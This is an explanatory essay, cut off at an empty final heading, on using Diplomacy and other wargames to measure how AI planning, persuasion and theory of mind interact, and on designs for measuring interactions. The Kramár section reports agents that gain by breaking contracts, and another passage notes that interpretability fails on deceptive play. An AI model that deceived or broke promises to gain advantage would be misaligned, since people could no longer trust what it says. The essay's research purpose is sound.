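# Using wargames to measure how an AI system's capabilities affect one another

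## What is a wargame, and which AI capabilities does it bring together?

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which players make decisions and fixed rules or a referee determine the consequences. The best-known early example is Kriegsspiel, in which nineteenth-century Prussian officers moved pieces over a map. The conflict doesn't have to be a war. Companies use wargames to rehearse how a competitor might react to their plans, and health authorities use them to prepare for epidemics. In recent years researchers have begun to use AI systems as players, especially language models, which are programs that learn to write text from very large amounts of existing text.

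Most tests of AI systems measure one capability at a time, for example with a set of planning puzzles and a separate set of persuasion tasks. A player in a wargame has to plan, work out what the other players want and persuade some of them, all within one turn and against opponents who respond. A wargame therefore looks like a good place to find out whether one capability helps, harms or hides another, but running one does not by itself measure these effects. Seven people who spend an afternoon playing the board game Diplomacy use all of these capabilities without measuring anything. It is much harder to establish that a study has measured how capabilities affect one another than that a game uses many of them.

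### Players, moves and adjudicators

*Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 studies of AI in wargames, divides participants into players and adjudicators. A player analyses the situation, proposes moves and faces the results. An adjudicator, which can be a person, a rulebook or a computer program, determines what each move achieves.

Suppose the conflict is an influenza outbreak in two neighbouring counties, each with a player as its health director. The northern director announces that she will close the schools for two weeks and asks the south for forty ventilators. The southern director, whose wards are filling up, offers ten in exchange for nurses. The adjudicator, an epidemiologist, rules that the closures slow the spread but also keep a fifth of the north's nurses at home with their children. The north therefore has no nurses to trade, and the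 players start the next turn from that situation.

The example is an open-ended wargame because nobody wrote down in advance that closing schools would reduce the number of available nurses. In an open-ended wargame, players state their moves, or the adjudicator states the outcomes, in free-form language. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) explains that players say what they would do in the situation, anything possible in real life counts as a valid move, and a moderator settles the outcome where the rest of the game depends on it. The paper also reports that wargames are usually divided by purpose into those that study how a strategy fares as the situation varies and those that train the players. Measuring an AI player fits neither category very well, because it uses the conflict only as a means of studying the player.

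Some exercises that look like wargames fall outside the definition. Matlin and colleagues excluded from their review any game with a single move, and any poll of language models that its designers had presented as a game, because neither is interactive. For example, a model that answers one question about a missile crisis doesn't face an opponent or the consequences of its answer.

Matlin and colleagues classify wargames on two axes, the freedom of the player and the freedom of the adjudicator, which gives four combinations. They argue that the single scale designers have traditionally used, from analytical games with strict rules to creative games based on discussion, mixes up these two kinds of freedom.

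| | Rule-bound adjudicator | Creative adjudicator |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-bound player | Diplomacy without messages: players only write orders, and fixed rules resolve them | Free Kriegsspiel: players move army pieces, and an umpire decides and explains what happens |
| Creative player | Diplomacy with messages: players tell each other anything they like, and the same fixed rules resolve the orders | ISIS Crisis: players propose actions in words and argue over what those actions would achieve |

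The table has two axes because the old line would put both Free Kriegsspiel and Diplomacy with messages somewhere in the middle, for opposite reasons. Each box describes a way of playing more than a particular game. For example, a group that plays Dungeons & Dragons purely as combat, strictly by the dice, moves it from the bottom right of the table to the top left.

For anyone who wants to measure something, the choice of adjudicator involves a real trade-off. Fixed rules give the same result for the same moves every time, which Matlin and colleagues think helps explain why games with free talk and fixed rules are so popular as AI benchmarks. The price is that talk can achieve only so much. The finest speech in Diplomacy moves no army unless another player writes an order because of it. A creative adjudicator can let a speech calm a crowd or split a coalition, but then the score depends partly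 on the adjudicator's judgement. (The abstract of the October 2025 revision of the review adds a further ingredient of open-endedness, the novelty that a game provides to observers.)

### The rules of Diplomacy

Researchers who study planning and negotiation together have most often used Diplomacy, a game Allan Calhamer designed in the 1950s. Readers need only a few rules from the current rulebook, Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), to follow the experiments.

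In Diplomacy, seven players each run one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War: Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 75 provinces, and 34 of them contain a supply centre. A power may keep one army or fleet for each centre it controls, and the first to control 18 centres wins. Russia starts with four centres and every other power with three, so twelve start unowned. Once those are taken, a player can gain a centre only by taking it from another player.

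Each turn, the players negotiate, then secretly write an order for each of their units, reveal all the orders together, and work out the results. Chance plays no part after the draw for countries at the start, so the next position follows entirely from the orders.

All units have equal strength and only one can stand in a province, so a unit cannot push out another without support. A neighbouring unit can give up its own move to add its strength to an attack or a defence, and two then beat one. Players may support each other's units without consent. When equal forces try to enter the same province they bounce, meaning that each stays where it was. An attack on a supporting unit cuts its support even if the attack fails, but an attack from the province into which the unit is giving support must dislodge the unit to cut it.

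Players may say anything during negotiation, and no agreement, even a written one, binds them. To show how units can block one another, Renegade Game Studios gives an example in which Russia's player lies to Germany's player that a Russian army will leave Prussia. Russia's player then orders the army to stay, and two German units get stuck behind it.

Diplomacy players call messages "press". In full-press games they negotiate freely, in private or in public. In public-press games every message goes to all players, and in no-press games they send no messages at all. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, point out that full-press and no-press Diplomacy are the same game except for the ability to communicate, since only the orders change the board. An experimenter can therefore remove communication and leave the rest of the game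 unchanged.

Some persuasion survives in no-press play, however, even though players cannot send messages. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette et al., 2019) notes that players use their orders as signals instead. They propose an alliance by supporting another player's unit, or propose a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland, which no unit may enter.

### One turn over Burgundy

*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example of how the success of one player's move depends on the other players' orders. France has armies in Paris and Marseilles, Germany has one in Munich, and Italy has one in Piedmont. France orders Paris to Burgundy. If the German army stays put, the French army takes Burgundy. If Germany also orders Munich to Burgundy, the two armies bounce and Burgundy stays empty. France can win the contest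 by having Marseilles support the move, which makes it two against one. But if Italy attacks Marseilles from Piedmont, the attack cuts the support, and the French and German armies bounce.

Now put a round of messages in front of those orders, and follow Germany's player.

Burgundy has no supply centre, so entering it gains a player nothing by itself. But it borders Munich, which has one, and a French army that reaches Burgundy in the spring can attack Munich in the autumn. A player who counted only this turn's gains would ignore Burgundy. Recognising its value takes planning, which means choosing present moves by their expected later consequences. Players also cannot check every possibility. Anthony and colleagues put the number of legal combinations of orders in a single turn at between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>64</sup>, whereas a chess player has fewer than 100 legal moves.

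Whether Germany's army can keep France out of Burgundy depends on what France does with its army in Marseilles. Germany's player has to judge whether France cares enough about Burgundy to commit a second army to it, and France's player has to make a similar guess about Germany. Working out what another agent believes, wants or intends is usually called theory of mind. Because all orders take effect at the same time, each player has to guess before seeing what the other does. A player who always responds in the same way is easy to exploit, so good players have to be somewhat unpredictable.

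If France does use both armies, Germany needs Italy to attack Marseilles. That takes persuasion, which means changing what another player believes or does by communicating. The attack would capture nothing this turn, so Germany's player has to offer something in return, perhaps a promise to keep German armies out of Tyrolia, which lies between Munich and Venice. The promise will only work if Italy's player is worried about Tyrolia. So persuasion here depends on theory of mind, and the two would be hard to separate by watching this conversation alone.

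The players then decide whether to keep their promises. Italy's player can accept the deal, then leave the army in Piedmont and forward Germany's message to France. Germany's player can take the favour, then march into Tyrolia next spring. Keeping a promise means giving something up now so that others will believe you later, so the decision is also partly one of planning.

How much negotiating helps a player depends on how the other players behave. Kramár and colleagues tested this with AI agents that exchanged formal contracts about the coming turn. When contracts were binding, agents that could make them won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not communicate. When agents could break contracts, even simple contract-breakers won almost three times as often as agents that always kept theirs. But once most of the other agents punished breaches, simple contract-breakers won less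 often than the honest agents. A contract-breaker that tuned its behaviour to such a population broke contracts very rarely and kept a slight advantage.

So a single score for "honesty" or "deceptiveness", measured without reference to particular opponents, would have predicted little about who won. But the agents chose contracts from a fixed notation and never had to persuade a reluctant ally in words, so the experiment is far more relevant to promise-keeping and planning than to persuasion.

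Diplomacy also leaves an unusually good record. A computer can read the orders, and *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae et al., 2015) uses them to establish who is supporting whom and who is attacking whom, without relying on what the players say. But the orders don't show why a turn went badly. If a French army stands in Burgundy at the end of this turn, the board looks the same whether Germany's player misread France, noticed the danger too late, made Italy a poor offer, or made a good offer to a player who lied.

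### Interpretability is not another skill

Interpretability is often listed with planning and persuasion, but it is a set of methods for examining a player rather than something the player does. Researchers use these methods to find out, from a model's internal activity, why it acts as it does. A researcher who applies them to Germany's player may learn whether the model meant to keep its promise about Tyrolia when it made it. The findings don't affect the German army's position in Munich or the number of supply centres Germany holds.

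Planning and persuasion interact if being better at one makes the other more useful. For interpretability, it therefore makes more sense to ask whether the examiner's reading of the player stays accurate when the player plans further ahead or begins to deceive.

An easier approach is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Matlin and colleagues warn that this text often misstates what produced the answer. In 2025 they also judged that existing interpretability methods could not explain tactical decisions in wargames that involve deception and reasoning about opponents.

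### Two meanings of "subsystem"

To learn how a player's parts affect one another, an experimenter has to be able to change one of them. "Part", or "subsystem", has two meanings here, and how to change one depends on which is meant.

It can mean a separately built piece of software. The standard example is Cicero, the first program to reach human-level performance at full-press Diplomacy (Meta Fundamental AI Research Diplomacy Team, 2022, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). Cicero combines a language model with algorithms for planning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Meta describes a module that uses the conversation and the board to predict what the other players will do and what they expect Cicero to do. An engineer can remove a module like this, which researchers call an ablation, or replace it with a weaker one, and still run the program.

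Even so, a part that can be removed cleanly may not be independent of the rest. Cicero uses its conversations to infer what other players believe and intend, and it writes its messages to advance its plans. Without conversation, the planner loses both information about the other players and a way to communicate with them.

"Subsystem" can also mean a capability of a single model. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) had ordinary language models play full-press Diplomacy without special training. One network reads a text description of the board and writes both the messages and the orders, so there is no separate persuasion component to remove. An experimenter can still forbid messages, tell the model to negotiate in a particular way, or score its orders separately from its effect on the other players. These methods are less precise than removing a component. For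 example, the same network negotiates and plans, so an instruction to negotiate harder may well change its planning too. Researchers may learn to find persuasion inside such a network and switch it off without disturbing anything else, but that would require an advance in interpretability.

It is clearer to call a separately built part a module, and to keep "capability" for something that one network does among other things. Ablating a module and changing a single model's instructions can both change the win rate, but they support different conclusions about what caused the change.

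### The case for testing capabilities together

Duffy and colleagues write that traditional benchmarks "often focus on isolated skills" and neglect how a model combines its capabilities against competitors. They recommend Diplomacy because the opponents adapt, success takes both tactics and persuasive communication, and a model has to keep its strategy and relationships coherent over many turns. The rules also give a clear result at the end.

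They add that nobody could solve the game by memorising training data. This is probably too strong, because Diplomacy has a large literature of strategy guides, and a language model may have been trained on much of it. But the training data cannot include how six particular opponents will behave in a new game. These arguments are reasons to build such a test, not yet evidence that capabilities behave differently in combination.

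Matlin and colleagues end the first version of their review, from September 2025, with six open problems. They list evaluation, long-horizon planning and faithful interpretability separately. On evaluation, they say the field has no standard way to measure an agent's ability over long tasks in which humans keep intervening. None of the six entries is about how one problem affects another, though two come close. On planning, they say researchers poorly understand how to combine planning algorithms with the reasoning a language model writes out. On interpretability, they name deception and opponent modelling as features of the games in which explanations fail.

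According to the abstract of the October revision, AI systems are rapidly approaching human experts at strategic planning, and their growing ability to influence large decisions calls for more research on interpretability. This ties the need for interpretability to progress in planning. An experiment could test whether the two actually conflict by improving a player's planning and then checking whether its reasons had become harder to read. The list of open problems includes no such experiment.

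## What can separate tests of each capability miss?

Suppose a language model finds a sound plan in 90 of 100 Diplomacy positions and, in a separate test, talks a reluctant ally into helping in 80 of 100 conversations. These two scores don't determine how often it will do both in the same turn. A tester could combine them to estimate that rate, but any rule for doing so is an assumption about the model that neither test checks.

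The simplest assumption is that the failures are independent, meaning that a bad plan makes a failed conversation neither more nor less likely. The chance of succeeding at both is then the product of the two success rates, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. This product is the independence reference, and a joint result can be above or below it for quite different reasons.

Some positions may make both planning and persuasion hard. If the ten bad plans all fall among the twenty failed conversations, the model succeeds at both in 80 of 100 turns. If the failures never coincide, it succeeds at both in 70. Neither capability has affected the other in either case, so a joint success rate between 0.70 and 0.80 is compatible with no influence. If the joint rate falls outside that range, at least one of the separate success rates must have changed when the model used the two capabilities together. A joint rate of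 0.55 could arise because a long negotiation distracts the model from its plan, or because its plans require concessions that no sensible ally would make. A rate of 0.88 would mean that persuasion had become easier, perhaps because a good plan gives the model something worth offering.

A result inside the range doesn't rule out influence either, since a benefit and a harm can cancel. The product also assumes that success requires both capabilities. If either a good plan or a helpful ally were enough to win, and failures were independent, the expected success rate would be 0.98.

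### Skills that work alone and fail together

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) applies the independence reference to skills so small that the experimenters could control almost everything else. Each skill was a soft prompt, a short block of learned numbers put in front of a model's input to make it perform one operation without changing the model itself. Six skills transform strings of digits. One moves the first digit to the end, which turns 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps each pair of neighbouring digits, which turns that result into 66747328. With both blocks in front of the original string, the model should perform both operations in that order.

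The experimenters tested 27 ordered pairs of digit skills on four open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and trained every skill three times. They counted a pair as interfering if its joint accuracy was significantly below the product of the two separate accuracies in at least two of the three training runs. For comparison, they let the model work in two calls, using the output of the first as the input to the second.

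All 27 pairs interfered on all four models. Average accuracy was between 0.9% and 6.4% in one call, compared with 88.2% to 100% in two calls on the same inputs. Three of the models had scored 100% on the separate skills, so the independence reference was also 100%, and overlapping failures on the separate skills could not explain the drop. Results were similar for a second set of skills, which edited names and totals in short records, with at most 7.6% in one call and at least 99% in two. For this set, the experimenters used a different criterion, a significant gap of at least 10 percentage points between one call and two.

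Two calls give the model more computation and a written intermediate result, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. A later test shows more clearly what isolated scores can miss. On two of the models, the experimenters retrained each digit skill next to particular partner blocks, and median joint accuracy rose to 98.0% and 95.3%. They then replaced the partners with separately trained blocks for the same operations. Every replacement scored at least 90% alone, so isolated tests would have passed the replacements as well as the original partners, yet median joint accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5%.

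Diplomacy players are not built from soft prompts, and these models are tiny by current standards. How the experimenters installed a skill also mattered a great deal. When they gave the largest model written instructions instead of soft prompts, it came within 10 points of its two-call accuracy on 16 of the 18 pairs that edited different parts of a record. A model that plans and negotiates from ordinary instructions may therefore be much less brittle. The experiment shows that a model can score almost perfectly on two skills tested separately and still fail almost every time it has to combine them, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens with planning and persuasion.

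### A persuader that does not ask

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses tests much closer to what a Diplomacy player does. It tested o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in April 2025. Because o3 is far behind today's models, its scores are more useful for comparing the tests than for judging what AI can do now.

In the game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, while the target knows five and has its own likes and dislikes.

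Moore and colleagues arranged the proposals' effects so that a persuader who shares facts indiscriminately will fail. Suppose the persuader wants proposal A and the target starts out preferring C. The target likes fast development, safety and public trust. If it learns that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety, it switches to A. But if it also learns that B speeds up development and raises public trust, it switches to B. The persuader therefore has to share the first two facts and withhold the other two.

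The persuader can see what the target knows and values in the REVEALED condition, but has to ask or infer this in the HIDDEN condition. HIDDEN is meant to require what the paper calls "planning theory of mind": finding out what is in someone's mind, predicting how a new fact would change it, and choosing what to say accordingly.

The target differed across the three experiments. In Experiment 1 it was a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and always chose the proposal that best fitted its values given what it knew, so rhetoric had no effect on it. In Experiment 2 the targets were people. The experimenters assigned them values and gave them a bonus for choosing well according to those values. In Experiment 3 people acted on their own values, which Moore and colleagues had estimated from a survey. The table shows the share of games in which the target ended up choosing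 the persuader's proposal.

| Target | Condition | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | HIDDEN | 6% | 29% |
| Program | REVEALED | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | HIDDEN | 51% | 34% |
| People with assigned values | REVEALED | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | HIDDEN | 43% | 37% |
| People with their own values | REVEALED | 94% | 54% |

Chance is low in this game. A persuader who reveals *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, must avoid the two harmful facts and hit both useful ones. The probability is

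(7/9)<sup>n</sup> × [1 − 2(6/7)<sup>n</sup> + (5/7)<sup>n</sup>],

which peaks at about 7.5% when *n* is six. Against the program in HIDDEN, then, o3 did no better than a persuader picking facts at random. Its conversations fit that description. It asked the program 4.7 questions per game about what it knew or wanted and disclosed 5.3 facts, whereas people asked 6.1 questions and disclosed 2.5 facts. Once the experimenters displayed the target's mind on the screen, o3 won nearly three times as often as people did. The display raised o3's success by 59 points and didn't help people at all, and a difference between differences of this kind is what researchers mean by an interaction.

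Under HIDDEN, o3 could persuade people but not the program. Moore and colleagues divide the task into eliciting what the target thinks and computing which facts would then change its choice. o3 was very good at computing but bad at eliciting. It could still persuade people because they often reveal what they think without being asked. For example, someone who asks which option would do most for the environment has told the persuader what they value. In the HIDDEN games of Experiment 2, o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game and still won about half the games.

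That can't be the whole explanation, because facts chosen using volunteered information should have changed the program's choice too. Moore and colleagues worked out what the program would have chosen after reading the same conversations. In the HIDDEN games of Experiment 2, o3 would have won 2% of the time instead of 51%, and human persuaders 2% instead of 34%. So both were winning people over by means that didn't affect the program's choice. Some of this is harmless, because when two proposals were equally good, the program kept its original choice, while a person could go along with the persuader and be no worse off. Targets in Experiment 2 virtually never chose worse than the program would have, and in 19% of games they chose better. In Experiment 3, a persuader could also try to change what people cared about.

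A tester who used only one of these tasks would have confidently drawn a misleading conclusion. In HIDDEN games against the program, o3 looks like a hopeless persuader. In REVEALED games against the same program, it looks like an expert at acting on other minds. In conversations with people, it looks at least as persuasive as a human, and the tester might well infer that it must understand its audience. Each score is accurate for its task, but it is a mistake to take a high score on persuasion as proof of theory of mind, or the reverse.

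The details warrant caution. In both experiments with human targets, o3's lead in HIDDEN was too small to be statistically significant. Moore and colleagues also excluded many games because the target's first choice didn't match its values, and the 94% figure comes from only 18 games. o3's failure against the program also doesn't prove that it lacked a model of other minds. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that weak multi-step planning, weak working memory, or a poor fit with an unnaturally unhelpful partner could produce the same pattern.

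How well these results apply to Diplomacy depends on which kind of target an opponent resembles. Germany's player, who needs Italy to attack Marseilles, first has to discover that Italy is worried about Tyrolia. Italy's player may not volunteer this and, unlike any of Moore's targets, may have a reason to lie about it. Success with cooperative people is weak evidence that a system would succeed in that conversation, and because Italy's player can be charmed, failure with a program that can't be is weak evidence that it would fail.

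### Which conclusions a set of scores supports

Reynolds (2026) gives a general account of this kind of mistake in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. People usually reason from a benchmark score to a capability, then to performance in a product, and then to results in practice. Reynolds's principle is that good evidence for each step, established separately, is not enough to support the whole chain.

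Separate tests can miss failures that occur in a step none of them covers. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers reviewing drafts from a product built on such a model catch 99% of invented citations. Suppose also that the product fails to find a controlling case on 20% of requests, and nothing in the draft reveals the omission. A fifth of the finished memos would then be defective, though both original figures would still be correct. Multiplying those figures would not reveal the problem, because the benchmark didn't test the search for cases and the review study counted only invented citations. To catch such gaps, Reynolds proposes comparing five things wherever an assessment moves from one study to another: the system, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period.

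Matching all five still isn't enough. Let *B* be a system's benchmark score, *D* the quality of its draft and *Z* the quality of the memo after review. Then

P(Z | B) = Σ<sub>d</sub> P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B).

The chance of a good memo from a system with a given benchmark score is a sum over the possible drafts. Each term is the chance of that draft multiplied by the chance that review turns it into a good memo *for a system with that score*. A separate study of review usually measures only P(Z | D), which averages the second chance over systems. Using that average instead is safe if the benchmark score doesn't help predict how review will go once the quality of the draft is known.

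An average catch rate can wrongly predict which system's errors will get past reviewers. In a hypothetical example, a high-scoring system produces 10 defective drafts in 100, mostly with missing cases, and reviewers catch 6. A low-scoring system produces 30 in 100, all with invented citations, and reviewers catch all 30. Overall, the reviewers catch 36 of the 40 defective drafts, or 90%. Applying that rate to both systems predicts that reviewers will miss one defective draft from the better system and three from the worse, but they miss four from the better system and none from the worse.

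The same thing could easily happen with planning and persuasion. A stronger planner may produce plans that need three allies to move at once, while a weaker one may only ask one neighbour for a small favour. A persuasion test with simple requests would then overstate how well the best planners succeed at persuasion.

Reynolds concedes that existing theories of test validity already cover this principle, and presents the contribution as a procedure for finding where capabilities combine badly. People ignore the principle, even though some may find it obvious. Reynolds cites vendors who advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools retrieved text from trusted databases. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

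The argument also means that running one model through a wargame can't show whether separate tests of planning and persuasion predict wargame results. Fifty games give a tester direct evidence of how that model performs in those games, so the tester no longer has to infer it from the separate scores, but they don't confirm that the inference would have been right. The model has the same planning score in every game, so the score can't explain why it won some and lost others. To find out whether the separate scores are predictive, a tester has to run several different models through both the separate tests and the wargame. Drawing conclusions about a real crisis from a wargame score would require further inference.

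### If one general ability explains most of the differences

This would matter much less if models differed mainly in a single general ability. A model that did well on planning puzzles would very probably also do well at persuasion and at any task that combined the two. A tester could then rank models as wargame players from their scores on separate tests, without running a wargame.

There is a good deal of evidence for such an ability. Researchers look for it with factor analysis, which tries to explain the correlations among many tests with a few underlying scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the results of 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the total variance. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a leaderboard from July 2026. Among the 96 model configurations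 with scores on all twelve benchmarks, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared.

The general factor also does well at prediction, which is a harder test than correlation. Four of Zhu's benchmarks stand in for paid professional work or the use of tools over many steps, which already call for several capabilities at once. A plain average of a model's other scores explained 77% of the variance in these four. A summary with three factors raised that only to 81%, and the gain disappeared with some statistical methods. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) used a model's answers to 16 well-chosen questions to predict its accuracy on 112 tasks it had not yet attempted, with an average error below 7 percentage points. The paper's method, however, used several ability dimensions, which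 worked better than one.

The objection is therefore largely right about ranking models on familiar kinds of tests, and anyone who proposes an elaborate new test should first check what a simple average would have predicted. But these figures describe differences between models, whereas interference happens within each model. Suppose ten models each score exactly half their independence reference on a joint task. Their separate scores would predict their ranking perfectly but overestimate every joint score by a factor of two. A tester could correct this by halving the predictions, but would need to run the joint task first to learn that correction.

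A general factor also doesn't predict what will happen if a developer changes one capability. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, stresses psychology's old distinction between general intelligence as a statistical summary and as a cause. Language models' scores on different tests may rise together because of a shared mechanism, because the models learn from overlapping text, or because later models are better at everything. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half the variance in the first factor. Removing the effect of date lowered the factor's share of variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty range for that drop includes zero. None of these explanations implies that extra training in negotiation would improve a model's planning or leave it intact.

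The strength of the factor may depend on which models a tester compares. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the leading component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among four models from late 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. These samples are too small to prove much. Zhu still found one dominant factor in a much larger sample taken well after reasoning models arrived. Both results can be right if general ability separates generations of models better than it separates models of the same generation. A tester choosing a player for a wargame will usually be comparing models of the same generation.

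Even the number of factors is unsettled. Zhu applied parallel analysis, which keeps only factors stronger than those in random data of the same size, and kept one. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Ryan Kearns applied the same method to a different set of scores and kept five. Individual tests can also be only weakly related to the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues gave up to ten models a set of psychological tests, and the combined score had a correlation of 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. For one component, a set of visual pattern puzzles, the correlation was only 0.09. With so few models, the 0.09 figure is imprecise, but it is a reason not to assume that scores on an untried task will follow the general factor.

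Differences in general ability between models can make two capabilities appear to help each other when they don't. Suppose a weak model succeeds 50% of the time at planning and 50% at persuasion, and a strong model succeeds 90% of the time at each. If failures are independent within each model, the weak model succeeds at both together 25% of the time and the strong one 81%, an average of 53%. A tester who pools the two models sees an average of 70% on each separate test, multiplies these averages to get a reference of 49%, and finds that the joint result is four points higher. The extra four points come from mixing a weak model with a strong one, and they disappear when the tester computes the reference for each model separately.

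## How is an interaction between two capabilities measured?

To measure how planning and negotiation affect each other in Diplomacy, an experimenter has to vary both capabilities and see how the score changes. If a player that plans well and negotiates freely finishes with ten supply centres, that score alone doesn't show whether each capability contributed a fixed number of centres or the negotiation would have been worthless without a good plan.

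### Four kinds of game

The smallest design that can do this has four conditions. The player plans strongly or weakly, and the rules allow messages or forbid them. Let Y be the average number of centres in a condition, with a first digit of 1 for strong planning and a second digit of 1 for messages. Messages then add Y<sub>11</sub> − Y<sub>10</sub> for the strong planner and Y<sub>01</sub> − Y<sub>00</sub> for the weak one. The interaction effect is the difference between these two gains:

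I = (Y<sub>11</sub> − Y<sub>10</sub>) − (Y<sub>01</sub> − Y<sub>00</sub>).

Here are invented results for two players, A and B.

| Player and planning | No messages | Messages | Gain from messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, weak planning | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| A, strong planning | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| B, weak planning | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B, strong planning | 6 | 10 | 4 |

For player A, messages add two centres however well it plans, and strong planning adds four centres with or without messages. These are the main effects, meaning the average effect of each factor over the settings of the other, and the interaction is zero. For player B, messages add four centres when it plans strongly and none when it doesn't, so the interaction is four centres. Both players have the same main effects, and both score ten centres with both capabilities switched on and four with both switched off. An experimenter couldn't tell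 A from B without results from the conditions where only one capability is switched on.

The formula gives the same number if we ask how much more planning is worth with messages than without. For B, planning adds six centres with messages and two without. So the interaction doesn't show whether good plans make messages worth sending, or whether messages provide information that only a good planner can use.

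Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, used this formula on an AI agent that translates theorems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. They tested all eight on/off combinations of three tools, with 400 theorems in each. A search tool raised the share of faithful translations by 12.4 percentage points when the agent had no feedback from the Lean compiler, but by only 1.2 points when it did, an interaction of about −11 points. The tools probably overlap, since both draw on the same library. The agent with no tools made a single attempt instead of working in a loop, but this doesn't explain the result, because the interaction is still −9.75 points among the four conditions in which the agent also had a translation tool.

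A component can also lower a system's score without interacting with other components. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five additions to a language-model agent: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection. On a question-answering benchmark, a small model with tools alone scored 0.233 on average over ten runs, while the same model with all five additions scored 0.177. Liu calls this cross-component interference and defines it as any case in which adding a component lowers the score. But a planning prompt that wasted effort and lowered the score by the same amount in every combination would meet that definition with an interaction of zero. A formula with no interaction terms explained 92% of the variance in the 32 scores, and adding a term for each pair of components made it worse at predicting combinations it had not been fitted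 to. With only 32 scores, the experiment could not estimate the interactions precisely, so this is weak evidence that they are absent.

To save money, researchers often add or remove one component at a time. As *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) points out, this method cannot reveal that two components help only in combination. Each appears useless when added alone and appears responsible for the whole benefit when removed from the full system. With four components, the paper tested eight of the 16 possible combinations, chosen so that interactions between pairs don't distort the main effects. However, such a design cannot distinguish the interaction between two components from the interaction between the other two.

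### Centres, ratios or finishing places

The sign of an interaction can depend on how the experimenter scores the game. Suppose messages raise a weak planner's score from two centres to four and a strong planner's from eight to twelve. The strong planner gains two more centres than the weak one, so the interaction is +2 in centres. On a logarithmic scale, which treats equal ratios as equal gains, the interaction is negative because the weak planner's score doubles while the strong planner's rises by only half. The interaction is also negative in finishing places if the weak planner climbs from sixth to fourth and the strong one from second to first. If the strong planner had gone from eight centres to sixteen, the interaction would have been +6 in centres and zero on the logarithmic scale.

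*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a 100-kilometre drive, where the same 10 km/h increase saves 30 minutes for a driver going 40 km/h but only about 14 for one going 60. Psychologists call an interaction removable if it disappears under some rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order. The interactions that survive every such rescaling are those that cross over, for example when messages help one planner and hurt the other. The persuasion game of Moore and colleagues produced a crossover, since o3 did worse than human persuaders when it wasn't shown the program's simulated mind and better when it was.

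Player B is a borderline case. If messages add exactly nothing for the weak planner, no rescaling that keeps different scores distinct can remove the interaction. But measured averages are never exact, and if the weak planner's true average rose from 4 centres to 6.7, its proportional gain would match the strong planner's. The experimenter would have to rule out a gain of that size before claiming an interaction on the logarithmic scale.

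The right scale depends on the question. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that a response probability is interesting only for what it reveals about an underlying quantity, so researchers have to specify how the two are related. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, put more weight on the decision at hand. In their simulated company, a mentoring programme cuts resignations from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote staff and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site staff. The proportional reduction is larger among remote staff (76% against 30%), but a company that wants to keep as many people as possible should mentor the on-site staff, where resignations fall by 13.9 percentage points instead of 3.4.

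A developer who wants to know how many extra wargames a negotiation module will win should use the win rate, but a researcher asking whether two capabilities influence each other has a reason to prefer its logarithm. Suppose a task requires both a sound plan and a willing ally, and the two succeed independently. Better planning raises the chance of a sound plan from 0.5 to 0.9, and better persuasion raises the chance of a willing ally from 0.4 to 0.8. Better persuasion then raises the task's success rate from 0.20 to 0.40 for the weak planner and from 0.36 to 0.72 for the strong one. The interaction in success rates is the difference between these gains, +0.16, although neither capability has affected the other. On the logarithmic scale the interaction is zero, because taking logarithms turns the product of the two probabilities into a sum.

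Composite scores need the same scrutiny. Duffy and colleagues score a Diplomacy game by adding the year a player survives to, its number of supply centres and a bonus for winning early. One more year of survival therefore counts as much as one more centre. That may be sensible for ranking models, but an interaction could appear or vanish if a year counted for half a centre. Experimenters should choose and justify a scale before they see the results, because someone who chooses afterwards can often get the sign they prefer for the interaction. They should also report the results on the other scales.

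Limits on the score cause a cruder version of the problem. *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, gave 12 models a tool that tracks the state of the talks and then added a planning step. The combination significantly improved six models. Most of the others were already strong and had little room to improve. A harder negotiation might show the strong models benefiting too, so these results don't establish that the effect of planning support depends on a model's general strength.

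### Changing one capability and little else

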